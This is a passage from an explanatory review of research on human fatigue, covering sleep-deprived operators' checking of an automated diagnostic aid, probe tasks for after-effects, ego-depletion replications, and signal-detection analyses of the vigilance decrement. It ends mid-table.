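Researchers in Berlin used a later version of the simulator and found that tired people were less willing to trust a machine that does the looking for them. If tired people save effort by looking less, they should be more willing to trust it.

The researchers added an automated aid that named the cause of each fault. The operator could accept its diagnosis or first verify it against the relevant readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. The readings were hidden until she clicked on them, so the researchers could calculate what share of the necessary ones she had looked at. They told participants that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

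Each of the 32 engineering students worked one session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and another between 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available only in the middle three. It gave correct diagnoses until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave a wrong one. Half of the students encountered this error in the day session and half in the night session.

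People checked more at night, looking at 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% by day, and spending 22.7 seconds on each diagnosis instead of 19.6. When the aid made its mistake, 7 of the 16 people working by day followed it, but only 1 of the 16 working at night did. If the time of day made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 times in 100. The two groups had also done their sessions in opposite orders, so differences in what they learned in the first session might have contributed.

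At night, people rated their effort higher and were slower at a secondary task, clicking an icon to confirm a communication link. By day they responded faster when they had the aid, but at night they slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. They did no worse at night on another secondary task, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute.

The primary task also suffered somewhat at night, when oxygen spent longer out of range than by day. How well the students protected their performance also depended on their aid. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that would also carry out the whole repair procedure if they approved it. Students with the more automated aid found faults as quickly at night as by day, but had more trouble at night than by day when the researchers removed it in the last block. Students with the diagnosis-only aid were slower at night when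 it first became available, but had no special difficulty when it was removed.

The people who checked least were rested. Among the 16 people who were given the wrong diagnosis during the day, the 7 who followed it had checked an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings, compared with 94.9% for the 9 who didn't. The seven had also checked less as the session went on, and when the wrong diagnosis came they checked only 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the other nine checked all of them.

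A fall in checking over a long session is not enough to show that someone is tired. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before it made a mistake, so participants may have checked less because they had learned to trust it. If so, they trusted it more than its record justified, since an aid that is wrong 8% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 36 diagnoses right in a row.

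### Why do people keep some checks and drop others?

Both experiments used versions of the same simulator and tested people after a night without sleep, but the Hull operators looked less and the Berlin operators looked more. The most likely explanation is that looking served a different purpose in each experiment.

In Berlin, participants needed the checks to fix the fault correctly. If they ordered the wrong repair, the fault remained and they had to keep controlling the system by hand, so they soon felt the consequences of skipping a check. In Hull, participants usually found nothing wrong when they looked at the cabin, and an alarm would sound if the values moved out of range. An operator who wanted to protect her main result might sensibly keep the first kind of check and cut down on the second.

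This cannot be the whole explanation, because sleepy people sometimes do more routine checking. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues gave 49 people a similar task with an automated aid, at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. They did not keep anyone awake beforehand, so they were testing the effect of time of day rather than a lost night's sleep. The 5 a.m. group checked the oxygen and nitrogen readings more often before any fault occurred, although an alarm would have warned them of one.

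This group also became more thorough when the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, while the afternoon group treated the wrong diagnosis the same way as the correct ones. But the extra checks did not improve the result. In both groups, only about 17% of repairs were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 66% later, when people had no aid. Clegg and colleagues gave about an hour of training on the task, whereas the Berlin students had four hours and then had to pass a test. People may need that much practice to recognize that a reading contradicts the aid.

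Spare effort probably also affects whether tired people keep checking. The Hull operators had to diagnose every fault themselves. An aid that suggests the diagnosis reduces the effort the main task requires, which may leave a tired person able to make a check they would otherwise skip. The Berlin researchers also suggested that people checked more at night partly to keep themselves awake, which would work only when they were not already busy.

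Clegg and colleagues' results on a second task give some support to this. In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), people steer a moving target, manage fuel, answer radio messages and watch for changes in lights and gauges, all on one screen. Participants did as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. on nearly everything except noticing a red warning light, which they did 64% of the time in the early morning and 85% in the afternoon. This difference appeared only when the steering was difficult. People generally rate watching the lights and gauges as the least important of the four jobs.

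These results suggest that a tired person is likely to keep a check if the main result visibly depends on it and they have effort to spare, and to drop it if the work is heavy and some other safeguard seems to exist. No single experiment has tested this combination. A good test would give sleepy operators the same aid under light and heavy workloads, and vary what happens to them when they accept a wrong diagnosis. If they checked just as much under the heavy load, spare effort would not be the explanation.

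Instructions probably matter too. The Berlin researchers explicitly told people to check, so their result applies better to workplaces where everyone knows checking is part of the job than to those where people check only out of personal habit.

### What does the extra effort cost?

The Hull sleep experiment measured the strain of compensating only by asking people to rate it. Such ratings can be useful. *Effects of caffeine and blue-enriched light on spare visual attention*, a study of people operating simulated space equipment by remote control, notes that other researchers had found reported workload more sensitive to sleep loss than performance. The demands of a well-practised task don't change when the operator is tired, so the study attributes the higher ratings to reduced spare attention. As in Earle and colleagues' experiment, though, people may report more strain because they think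 they should feel it.

Nakagawa, Sugiura and colleagues (2013), in *Compensatory Effort Parallels Midbrain Deactivation during Mental Fatigue*, looked for a physical sign of the strain of maintaining performance. They analysed results from 29 young men who spent two hours picking out squares of medium brightness and tones of medium pitch. Easy blocks, with large differences in brightness and pitch, alternated with hard blocks, with small differences. The researchers encouraged the men to keep up their performance, kept clocks out of sight and scanned their brains during roughly the first and last half hours.

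Nakagawa and colleagues expected the areas that control attention to become more active as the men tried harder, but no area did. Activity fell in several parts of the brain, and in the midbrain it fell more for the hard task than for the easy one. They suggested that the men were suppressing a signal that normally makes people rest. On this view, compensation strains the body because it overrides a safeguard against overwork.

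That is only one reading of the scans. The researchers assumed that the hard task required more effort without measuring effort directly, and a midbrain that had just become less responsive might look the same. The men's accuracy also fell on both tasks, so any compensation was incomplete. The experiment shows that two hours of demanding work changes brain activity, but not how much successful compensation strains the body. To show that, researchers would have to find people whose performance held steady and show that they were under greater physical strain than people who let it fall.

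### When trying harder is not enough

Some main tasks do get worse. Zhang and colleagues kept eight men awake in confinement for 72 hours and compared them with 12 men who had slept normally and were not confined. Both groups worked through 11 emergency procedures for a simulated spacecraft. The sleepless men took longer overall, and their manual operations slowed by about 30% between the 9th and 33rd hours. These results are not decisive, because a technical failure destroyed the data from four more sleepless men, and the gap between the groups did not reliably widen over the three days, as it should have if lost sleep was the cause.

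*On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* reports that isolation alone did not affect volunteers' ability to manually dock a simulated spacecraft. When they also went without sleep, they docked successfully less often, used more fuel and strayed further from the correct position and angle.

Other studies have found losses in steering. In *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, people stayed awake for 35 hours and, every three hours, did the same four-part task that Clegg and colleagues used, plus two other mental tests. Of the four parts, only steering got significantly worse, and it began to decline before performance on the two other tests did. Clegg and colleagues found no loss in steering at 5 a.m., but their participants had not been awake for a day and a half.

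Docking and steering give operators little chance to save effort in the ways the life-support simulator allows. The pilot has to correct the craft's position continually, so a lapse of a second or two immediately causes an error. In the life-support system, automatic controllers handle most of the regulation, and an operator who checks late can often still correct a problem. This slack may do as much as extra effort to keep the main-task score steady.

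Extra effort also does little to help people handle the unexpected. In a review published in 2000, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne concluded that interest and extra effort could protect logical, rule-based work after short sleep loss, but did not prevent harm to decisions that required people to deal with surprises, revise a plan, think of something new or ignore distractions. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* likewise reports that people who have lost sleep have particular trouble responding to unexpected or unannounced changes, although other abilities, such as searching working memory, are generally resilient.

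The Hull experiment could not have revealed much of this weakness, because its operators had practised handling all three types of fault in training, though they didn't know when one would occur. The wrong diagnosis in Berlin was more surprising, and the sleepy group did better there. But those students knew that the aid could be wrong, and the checks they had been making all night were enough to expose its mistake without their having to come up with a new plan.

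## Do tired people choose easier methods on the next task?

To look for the after-effects on Hockey's list, researchers use a probe task, which is a short, unrelated task that people do after the main work and ideally before it as well. A control-room operator who has become careless about her temperature gauge by the end of a night shift may just be sick of that gauge, but if she is also careless with a puzzle she has barely seen before, the night's work has probably affected her more generally.

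### Why early fatigue tests found so little

In 1921 the psychologist Bernard Muscio advised his colleagues to stop looking for a test of fatigue and to drop the word "fatigue" from scientific discussion. *The construct of psychological fatigue* (Earle, 2004) reviews the attempts that followed. In 1937, Warren and Clark kept people on duty for up to 65 hours and found little or no loss on a range of mental and motor tasks. In 1955, however, Fraser had people watch a display for an hour after a flight and report the occasional odd item. They did worse after flights of more than ten hours, but not after flights of one or two.

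Broadbent returned to Muscio's question in his 1979 paper "Is a fatigue test now possible?" He analysed the conditions under which after-effect tests had worked and stressed that the effects had often been hard to find.

Earle gives three common explanations for the failures, crediting them to the psychologist Dennis Holding and others. A change of task may be refreshing in itself. Motivated people can also make an extra effort for a few minutes, which is all that most tests require. Fraser's test lasted an hour, which may be why it succeeded. The third explanation is that researchers were measuring how well tired people could perform, whereas fatigue mainly affects how much effort they are willing to make.

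If tired people do choose easier methods, a task meant to detect this has to offer a choice of methods. Mental arithmetic has few shortcuts, so a tired person who wants the right answer has to do the work. A better test offers a demanding method that usually succeeds and an easy one that often fails. The easy method has to be tempting, but not so good that rested people use it too.

### Holding's choice between effort and risk

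Holding designed tests of this kind in the 1970s and called them COPE, for "choice of probability/effort". In 1974, he and Clark Shingledecker had people look for a faulty electrical resistor and let them choose a search that took less work but was less likely to succeed. Tired people chose it more often.

Barth, Holding and Stamford (1976) then tested whether physical exhaustion would have the same effect. Intense exercise did not change people's choices on a perceptual test modelled on the resistor search. On a test that required physical effort, though, people with tired legs took more risks to spare their arms. Tiring one set of muscles made people reluctant to use another, but apparently did not make them avoid mental work.

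Drivers also take more risks when they are tired. Brown, Tickner and Simmons found in 1970 that drivers overtook more dangerously after a long drive. But the drivers were still doing the same task, so the finding is not evidence that fatigue carries over to a new one.

### A puzzle with three methods

For their experiment with the cabin simulator, Earle and colleagues used a probe in which people look for a fault in a network. The screen shows 30 nodes in columns, joined by lines. One node is faulty, and the fault spreads along the lines to the nodes on its right. At first, only the nodes in the last column are marked, with a red cross if the fault has reached them and a green tick if it hasn't. Clicking on any other node reveals its condition. The aim is to find the faulty node quickly and with few clicks.

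There are three main methods:

- **Hypothesis testing** takes the most effort. The person studies the whole pattern of crosses and ticks, works out which nodes could have caused it, and checks only those. She has to keep the suspects in mind, but needs few clicks.
- **Tracing back** takes moderate effort. She starts at a red cross and follows the lines to the left until she reaches the fault. She has less to remember but usually clicks more often.
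- **Guessing** takes the least effort. She clicks on nodes more or less at random.

If the pattern leaves eight suspects and each click rules out half of those that remain, three clicks leave one suspect and a fourth confirms it. A person who clicks at random among the 25 hidden nodes and ignores what she learns needs 13 clicks on average.

In an early version, people relied too much on the easy methods, because clicking is quick and careless searches took hardly any longer than careful ones. So the researchers froze the screen for three seconds after every wrong choice. In the example, the careful person loses 9 seconds to wrong choices and the guesser loses 36.

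Earle chose the length of the penalty after a pilot study with 18 people, six for each of three delays. People tended to guess when the delay was 1.5 seconds and to plan carefully when it was 4.5 seconds. The three-second delay was the only one where the time before the first choice differed after light versus heavy work, and that difference was not statistically significant. Interviews with the participants also supported using three seconds.

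Tuning a probe this way makes sense, but it limits what we can conclude about work from the result. A shift to easier methods may be visible only when the penalty for errors is moderate. Rested people will take the shortcut too if the penalty is tiny, and tired people may avoid it if the penalty is severe.

### What 100 minutes of work did

Each of the 28 participants attended three sessions, several days apart. In each session they solved 25 networks, ran the cabin simulator for 100 minutes, and then solved 25 more. One, three or five of the automatic controllers failed during the first 50 minutes, and participants had to control those values by hand until the end. All participants had to pass a test of cabin control before the experiment.

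One group received standard instructions to keep the cabin within its limits. The other, motivated group heard the appeal about valuable scientific experiments and sustained effort.

Performance on the primary task remained steady in all but one condition, with cabin values out of range about 0.5% of the time. With five failures, the group given standard instructions let values go out of range 2.2% of the time, while the motivated group stayed at about 0.5%.

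On the puzzles afterwards, the motivated group made their first choice sooner than the other group, but needed more choices and took longer to find the fault, even allowing for how each person had done before the session. The researchers had predicted this pattern for a low-effort strategy. Practice might explain the faster first choice, but it should also have reduced the number of choices, as it seems to have done slightly in the other group.

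The longer solution times are weaker evidence than they seem, because each extra wrong choice automatically added three seconds. The changes were also small, at less than half a choice and less than three seconds per network.

Earle's thesis, written 11 years before the paper, appears to report the same experiment. The participants' ages and sexes match, as do several of the statistics. But the thesis applied a logarithmic transformation to the puzzle data, which reduces the influence of a few very long times, and some results came out differently:

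| Measure | Effect of motivation (paper) | Effect of motivation (thesis) | Effect of load (paper) | Effect of load (thesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first choice | Shorter | Shorter | Not significant | Shorter |
| Number of choices | More | More | Not significant | Not significant |
| Time to solution | Longer | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The effect on the number of choices is the strongest result because it was clear in both analyses. The effect on solution time depended on how the researchers treated the data.

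The two accounts also differ on the method. According to the thesis, the lightest session had two failures because people had found it hard to stay engaged with only one. The thesis also reports that both groups heard about the scientific experiments, and that the motivated group was also told that the research depended on their working very hard and that there was no point in taking part unless they tried their absolute hardest.

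### Fatigue and strategy did not match

The group results don't show that the people who felt most tired changed their methods most, which we would expect if fatigue made people choose easier methods. In the motivated group, reported fatigue hardly rose after the lightest session but increased steeply with load. Yet this group's shift towards easier methods did not depend significantly on load, so they seem to have taken shortcuts after the lightest session without feeling much more tired.

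The motivated group reported more effort at every level of load, so effort might explain the shift better. But reported effort also rose strongly with load, and the paper found no corresponding change in method.

The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of load. In the thesis, load did shorten the time before the first choice, which suggests there may have been a modest effect. That would only reduce the mismatch, because the number of choices, the clearest sign of a change in method, did not vary with load in either analysis.

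Alternatively, the instructions may have changed how people saw the puzzles. Someone who has just been urged to save a space mission may feel that the important work is over when the simulator stops. Bartlett's pilots similarly relaxed when they were close to home. To test this, researchers could give people the same instructions but only five minutes in the simulator. If those people also took shortcuts afterwards, long effort would not be the cause.

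Earle and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small but argued that the large effects made the findings generally unambiguous. The large effects are less reassuring than they sound, because in a small study only large effects can reach significance, even if the true effect is modest. The statistics imply that the analysis included puzzle data from about 25 people. With that many people split into two groups, a difference has to be at least 0.8 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary, to count as significant.

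Earle used the same puzzle in two more experiments and found no significant shift to easier methods. In one, people solved the networks faster after hard cycling than after lighter cycling, without needing more choices. This fits Barth, Holding and Stamford's finding that tired muscles don't necessarily make people avoid mental effort.

The other result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Twelve people ran the cabin simulator for an hour while cycling. They reported much more mental fatigue under a heavy mental load than under a light one, but none of the three puzzle measures changed significantly. The sample was too small to rule out an effect, and the cycling may have distracted people from their mental fatigue, as Earle suggested. But this was the second time that reported fatigue had risen without a clear change in method.

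### Other signs of a shift

Van der Linden, Frese and Meijman (2003), in *Mental fatigue and the control of cognitive processes*, compared people who had worked for two hours on demanding mental tasks with people who were not fatigued. Both groups took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. The tired group more often stuck to a rule that no longer worked, but did no worse on a simple memory task.

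The tired group also took longer to plan on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange pieces to match a pattern. In the cabin experiment, by contrast, tired people made their first choices quickly. Both findings would make sense if tired people plan more slowly when a task forces them to plan, and plan less when it doesn't. But nobody in either experiment did both puzzles, so this is only a guess.

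Van der Linden and colleagues concluded that fatigue impairs people's control over their own thinking. But the card-sorting errors could also reflect unwillingness to look for a new rule, since the old one is easier to use. Holding's test gave people a clear choice between an easy method and a hard one, but neither of these tests did, so their results can't distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of willingness.

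Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, studied students who had just taken a long final exam. When forming an impression of someone, these students gave more weight to the first information they received than students who were not tired did. Settling on a first impression saves the work of revising it. The difference disappeared when the students expected to justify their judgments, which suggests that they could still make the effort when they had a reason to. Exams can also leave students anxious or relieved, so tiredness may not have been the only cause.

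In *An Electromyographic Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Fatigue*, Salomone, Burle and colleagues (2021) recorded the electrical activity of people's thumb muscles, which let them see when a person had started to give the wrong answer but corrected it before pressing the button.

The 24 volunteers first spent about 24 minutes on a demanding task that combined judging numbers with remembering letters. For half of them, the numbers and letters appeared more slowly, which made the task easier. All of them then did the Simon task for 45 minutes, pressing a left or right button according to the colour of a circle and ignoring which side of the screen it was on. When the circle appeared on the opposite side from the correct button, they had to suppress an automatic urge to press the wrong one.

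Average speed and accuracy did not change significantly over the 45 minutes, but the muscle recordings did. This table compares the first and last thirds of the task:

| Measure | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the correct muscle became active | 235 ms | 226 ms |
| Time from muscle activity to button press | 125 ms | 132 ms |
| Trials in which the wrong muscle became active | 25% | 28% |
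| Wrong starts corrected, on conflicting trials | 81% | 76% |

People began to respond about 9 milliseconds sooner but took 7 milliseconds longer to finish the movement, so their total response time barely changed. Wrong starts also increased on the easy trials, where the circle was on the same side as the correct button. Salomone and colleagues took this as a sign that people were guessing quickly to save effort and had not simply lost the ability to suppress a wrong response.

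This is good evidence that people changed their method, but they did so during a single task. The experiment was also meant to test for an after-effect on a second task. People who had done the harder version of the first task performed no differently on the second, but they also reported no more fatigue, so there weren't two levels of tiredness to compare. There was also no rested group. The result is therefore only weak evidence against after-effects.

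### Does the failure of ego depletion matter here?

Researchers studying ego depletion asked a similar question about self-control. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, one group spends a few minutes on a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do the same second task. Earle and colleagues compared the after-effects they reported with findings on ego depletion.

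Vonasch, Vohs and colleagues (2017) reported in *Ego Depletion Induces Mental Passivity* that people who had to stay focused despite distractions were then more inclined to avoid consumer decisions. They also reported that people who felt depleted preferred passive activities such as resting and watching television. These findings look very much like a shift to low-effort strategies.

Large replications have cast serious doubt on ego depletion. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues published a test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. An earlier review of published studies had estimated the effect at about 0.6. In 2021, a second project, led by Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. A single experiment would need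 more than 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05.

These results count most directly against claims that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weaken performance on the next task. They also weaken confidence in unreplicated experiments with a similar design, such as those of Vonasch and colleagues.

The replications don't directly test the after-effects of long work. Their participants did not spend 100 minutes controlling a spacecraft cabin or two hours on demanding tasks, and their second tasks were not designed to show whether people chose an easy method or a hard one. Hockey's theory could even predict their results, since people who are only slightly tired can easily make an extra effort on a short test. The changes that Salomone and colleagues found are even less direct evidence about after-effects, because they occurred within a single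 task.

Even so, the replications are a reason to be cautious about the after-effect studies. Many small experiments found significant ego depletion effects before larger ones found almost no effect. The cabin experiment was smaller than many of those small experiments, had three outcome measures, and gave partly different results under two analyses. The objection that the replications used the wrong kind of task defends the theory only if the right kind reliably produces an effect, and the fault-finding puzzle produced one in only one of Earle's three experiments.

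A larger study with measures and analysis fixed in advance could settle much of this. In *Too Tired to be Honest*, Bialas, Boksem and colleagues (2025) describe plans for a registered report, in which a journal reviews the method before the researchers collect the main data. They intend to use a spot-the-difference task to test two competing accounts of how mental fatigue affects dishonesty. Claiming to have found a difference takes less effort than looking for one, so the task may offer tired people another kind of shortcut. When they presented the plans in May 2025, they had run only a pilot, which suggested that participants differed in how much mental fatigue they experienced.

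## Do people on long watches lose the ability or stop trying?

After-effect experiments rarely show whether tired people can't work carefully or would rather not. Research on long watches gets closer to an answer, because psychologists have spent more than 60 years separating the reasons a watcher might miss a signal.

During the Second World War, the Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long radar operators could look for faint echoes before they began to miss them. He built a blank dial with a pointer that jumped forward once a second. Now and then it jumped twice as far, and volunteers had to press a key when it did. In a two-hour session, they caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour, but only about 75% after that. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and hundreds of later experiments have reproduced it.

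*The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback about performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A telephone call is too short to restore much of whatever an hour of watching may have used up, so the volunteers probably still had the ability to see the jumps. But if they had merely stopped trying, an appeal to try harder should have helped.

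### What a missed signal can mean

Suppose the control-room operator is watching a temperature trace for small steps that mean a valve is sticking. The trace always wobbles a little, and small steps and wobbles sometimes look alike. In signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, each movement gives her some amount of evidence for a step, and she reports a step when the evidence passes a cut-off. A correct report is a hit, and a report of a wobble is a false alarm.

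Two numbers describe her performance. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can tell steps from wobbles. The response criterion, written c, measures how much evidence she wants before she reports a step. c is zero if she favours neither answer and positive if she is reluctant to report.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In this invented example, her hits fall from 84% to 69% for three different reasons:

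| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, with her mind elsewhere 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A supervisor who counts only missed steps can't tell the last three rows apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why counting false alarms helps. False alarms fall along with hits if the operator becomes stricter, but rise if she becomes less sensitive, because steps and wobbles then look more alike to her.

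In the last row, she sees as well as ever whenever she pays attention, and her cut-off hasn't moved. But the formulas assume that she always pays attention, so they give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn that periods of inattention are hard to distinguish from those two changes combined.

Only the stricter criterion is clearly a change in how she makes decisions, and even that may have nothing to do with saving effort. Klein and Feltmate describe the psychologist A. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, which found that watchers tend to report too many signals at first and then move towards the true rate. An operator who learns that valves rarely stick is right to want more evidence, and would want it even if she were fresh. The Berlin students who checked a reliable aid less and less may have been learning in a similar way.

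Lower sensitivity looks more like a loss of ability, but she may have chosen to give the trace less than her full attention. A lapse could be a daydream she allowed herself or a moment of sleep she could not prevent. The formulas therefore narrow down what went wrong, but they do not show whether she could have avoided it.

### Does sensitivity really fall?

Two teams reported conflicting results in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter but their sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman suggested that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But in 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast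 majority, including many slow tasks and tasks that needed no remembered standard.

In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses might not be real, because people in easy tasks make almost no false alarms. Suppose the operator's sensitivity is 4 all night and her criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. Her hits fall from 84% to 69%, as before. Her false alarms should also fall, but they start at only about 1 in 740 wobbles. She will probably make none in a block of 100 wobbles, early or late. The formula can't use a rate of zero, so researchers often replace it with a small number such as 1%. Her measured sensitivity then drops from 3.3 to 2.8, although her real sensitivity never changed.

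Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, which were animals without four legs, and these drew more false alarms than ordinary objects did. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, people had become stricter about responding but no less sensitive to the difference. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) defended the older view in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*. Klein and Feltmate accept that some apparent losses of sensitivity are false but think rejecting all of them is unwarranted, and they note that Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature.

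Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it at each strength. The result is usually an S-shaped curve, which moves sideways when people become stricter about reporting a signal and gets flatter when they become less sensitive. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because inattentive people miss even obvious signals.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults at the beginning and end of a visual watch. By the end, people were less sensitive to signals and stricter about reporting them, and they lapsed more often.

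Later studies have found little evidence that sensitivity declines. In an online replication, Gyles and colleagues (2021, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*) found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*) also attributed most of the decrement to lapses and a stricter criterion.

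In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) drew curves from existing data on 553 people. The curves showed more lapses and a change of criterion, rather than the highly significant loss of sensitivity that an earlier analysis of data from the same task had found. The researchers suggested that McCarley and Yamani's volunteers had partly forgotten the standard, not lost their ability to see.

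A larger experiment casts doubt on that explanation. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set value. The marks appeared in moving visual noise 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against such a loss. They traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

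Sensitivity may still fall on longer watches. Boksem, Meijman and Lorist (2005), in *Effects of mental fatigue on attention*, gave people a visual attention task for three hours without rest, and both misses and false alarms increased. A stricter criterion can't explain both increases, although careless guessing might. The experiments with curves were much shorter.

Lapses can also increase without a visible drop in performance. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley had 180 people act as cybersecurity officers for 12 minutes. Every second and a half, they saw four numbers and judged whether these came from normal or malicious network activity. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four, but people also got better at judging the numbers, and their detection rate barely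 changed. Performance can therefore stay steady while inattention grows, even if nobody is trying harder, because practice may offset the lapses.

### What do the rival theories predict?

People might become inattentive or stricter for many reasons, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decrement as an open question after more than 75 years. The main theories differ in what they expect to help:

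| Theory | Why performance falls | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Watching uses up a limited mental resource | Rest |
| Underload and mind-wandering | The task is too dull to hold attention | Livelier or more varied work |
| Rising opportunity cost | Other uses of attention begin to seem more worthwhile | A better reward, or less tempting alternatives |
| Hockey's goal regulation | The goal no longer seems worth the effort | A reason to value the goal, or more control over the work |
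| Metabolic change | Long mental work changes brain chemistry and makes control more costly | Rest, or a reward large enough to outweigh the cost |

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed the opportunity-cost theory, arguing that effort feels unpleasant because attention given to one task is not available for others. This overlaps with Hockey's later view that fatigue prompts people to reconsider their goals, and both theories predict that a reward should help. The strain of keeping performance steady is central to Hockey's model, while Kurzban's theory is mainly about what else people could be doing.

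The best-known evidence for a metabolic theory comes from Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022), who had people do hard or easy versions of mental tasks for more than six hours. In the hard group, the chemical messenger glutamate built up in a frontal area of the brain that helps control thought. These people also came to prefer rewards that arrived sooner or took less effort to get. Wiehler's team suggested that the need to keep glutamate in check makes further control more demanding.

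If that is right, Hockey's trade-off could have a physical basis. People could still decide how much effort to spend, but the same amount of effort would be more taxing. The experiment didn't show that glutamate caused the choices, and it measured preferences between rewards, not missed signals on a watch.

Supporters of depletion often point out that people get worse faster on harder watches. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* (Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that fainter signals or a second task make people slower and more likely to miss something. The researchers also measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain in 38 electricity-network controllers during normal work, and it rose less in those who were better at using familiar cues, such as patterns of failed circuit breakers. This suggests that skill makes the work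 less demanding.

If harder work takes more effort, Hockey's model also predicts that people will reach the limit of their effort budget sooner, so none of this shows that a resource runs out. The obvious test for which the theories make different predictions is to offer tired people a reward without letting them rest.

### Can a late reward bring performance back?

*Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review, describes a 2006 study by Maarten Boksem and colleagues in which volunteers could correct a wrong response within half a second. They corrected 73% of their errors when fresh but only 39% when tired. Fresh people usually slow down after a mistake, but the tired volunteers stopped doing so, and a brain signal that normally follows an error shrank to about a quarter of its size.

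The researchers then offered the tired volunteers money. Their speed returned completely, but their error rate did not improve. Slowing after errors recovered to only about a third of its original level, and the brain signal recovered only weakly. The reward restored the more visible part of performance but left much of the self-checking impaired. The volunteers may have decided that speed was the best way to earn the money, so the lasting errors don't prove that they were unable to be more accurate.

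Other experiments found a fuller recovery. In *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) tested people for two hours. Performance, pupil size and a brain response that reflects attention to the task all fell, then rose again when the researchers raised the reward. *The window of my eyes* (Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that a sufficient reward restored the pupil's response to the task.

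In a later experiment, *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* (2016), a reward restored performance even though people still said they were very tired, so how tired people feel is not a direct measure of what they can do. Tiredness and motivation also do not always change together. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection*, people worked for three one-hour blocks with short breaks between them. Their reported fatigue returned almost to its starting level after each break, but their motivation followed a different pattern.

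Reward does not always restore performance in tired people. In *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015) used 120 minutes of Sudoku puzzles to tire volunteers and tested their working memory with different amounts of money at stake. Performance got worse as fatigue rose, and money did not make up for the loss. They concluded that the volunteers were still engaged with the task but had become less able to do it.

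Timing may partly explain the conflict. A reward introduced after two hours is new, and its announcement breaks up the monotony, as Mackworth's telephone call did. Money offered from the start provides neither novelty nor a break. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the interruption, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same interruption without a reward.

### Feedback without extra rest

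Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, included such a group, though they tested feedback rather than money. A character flashed on a screen for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and people pressed a key if it was a 0 but not if it was a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, one group saw its accuracy score, while the other saw only that the block had ended.

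Robison and colleagues reasoned that if a resource was running out, feedback might improve performance overall, but the groups with and without feedback should decline at the same rate. If people were instead choosing how to divide their attention, feedback might reduce the decline.

| Experiment | People | Length | Decline in d′ without feedback | Decline in d′ with feedback |
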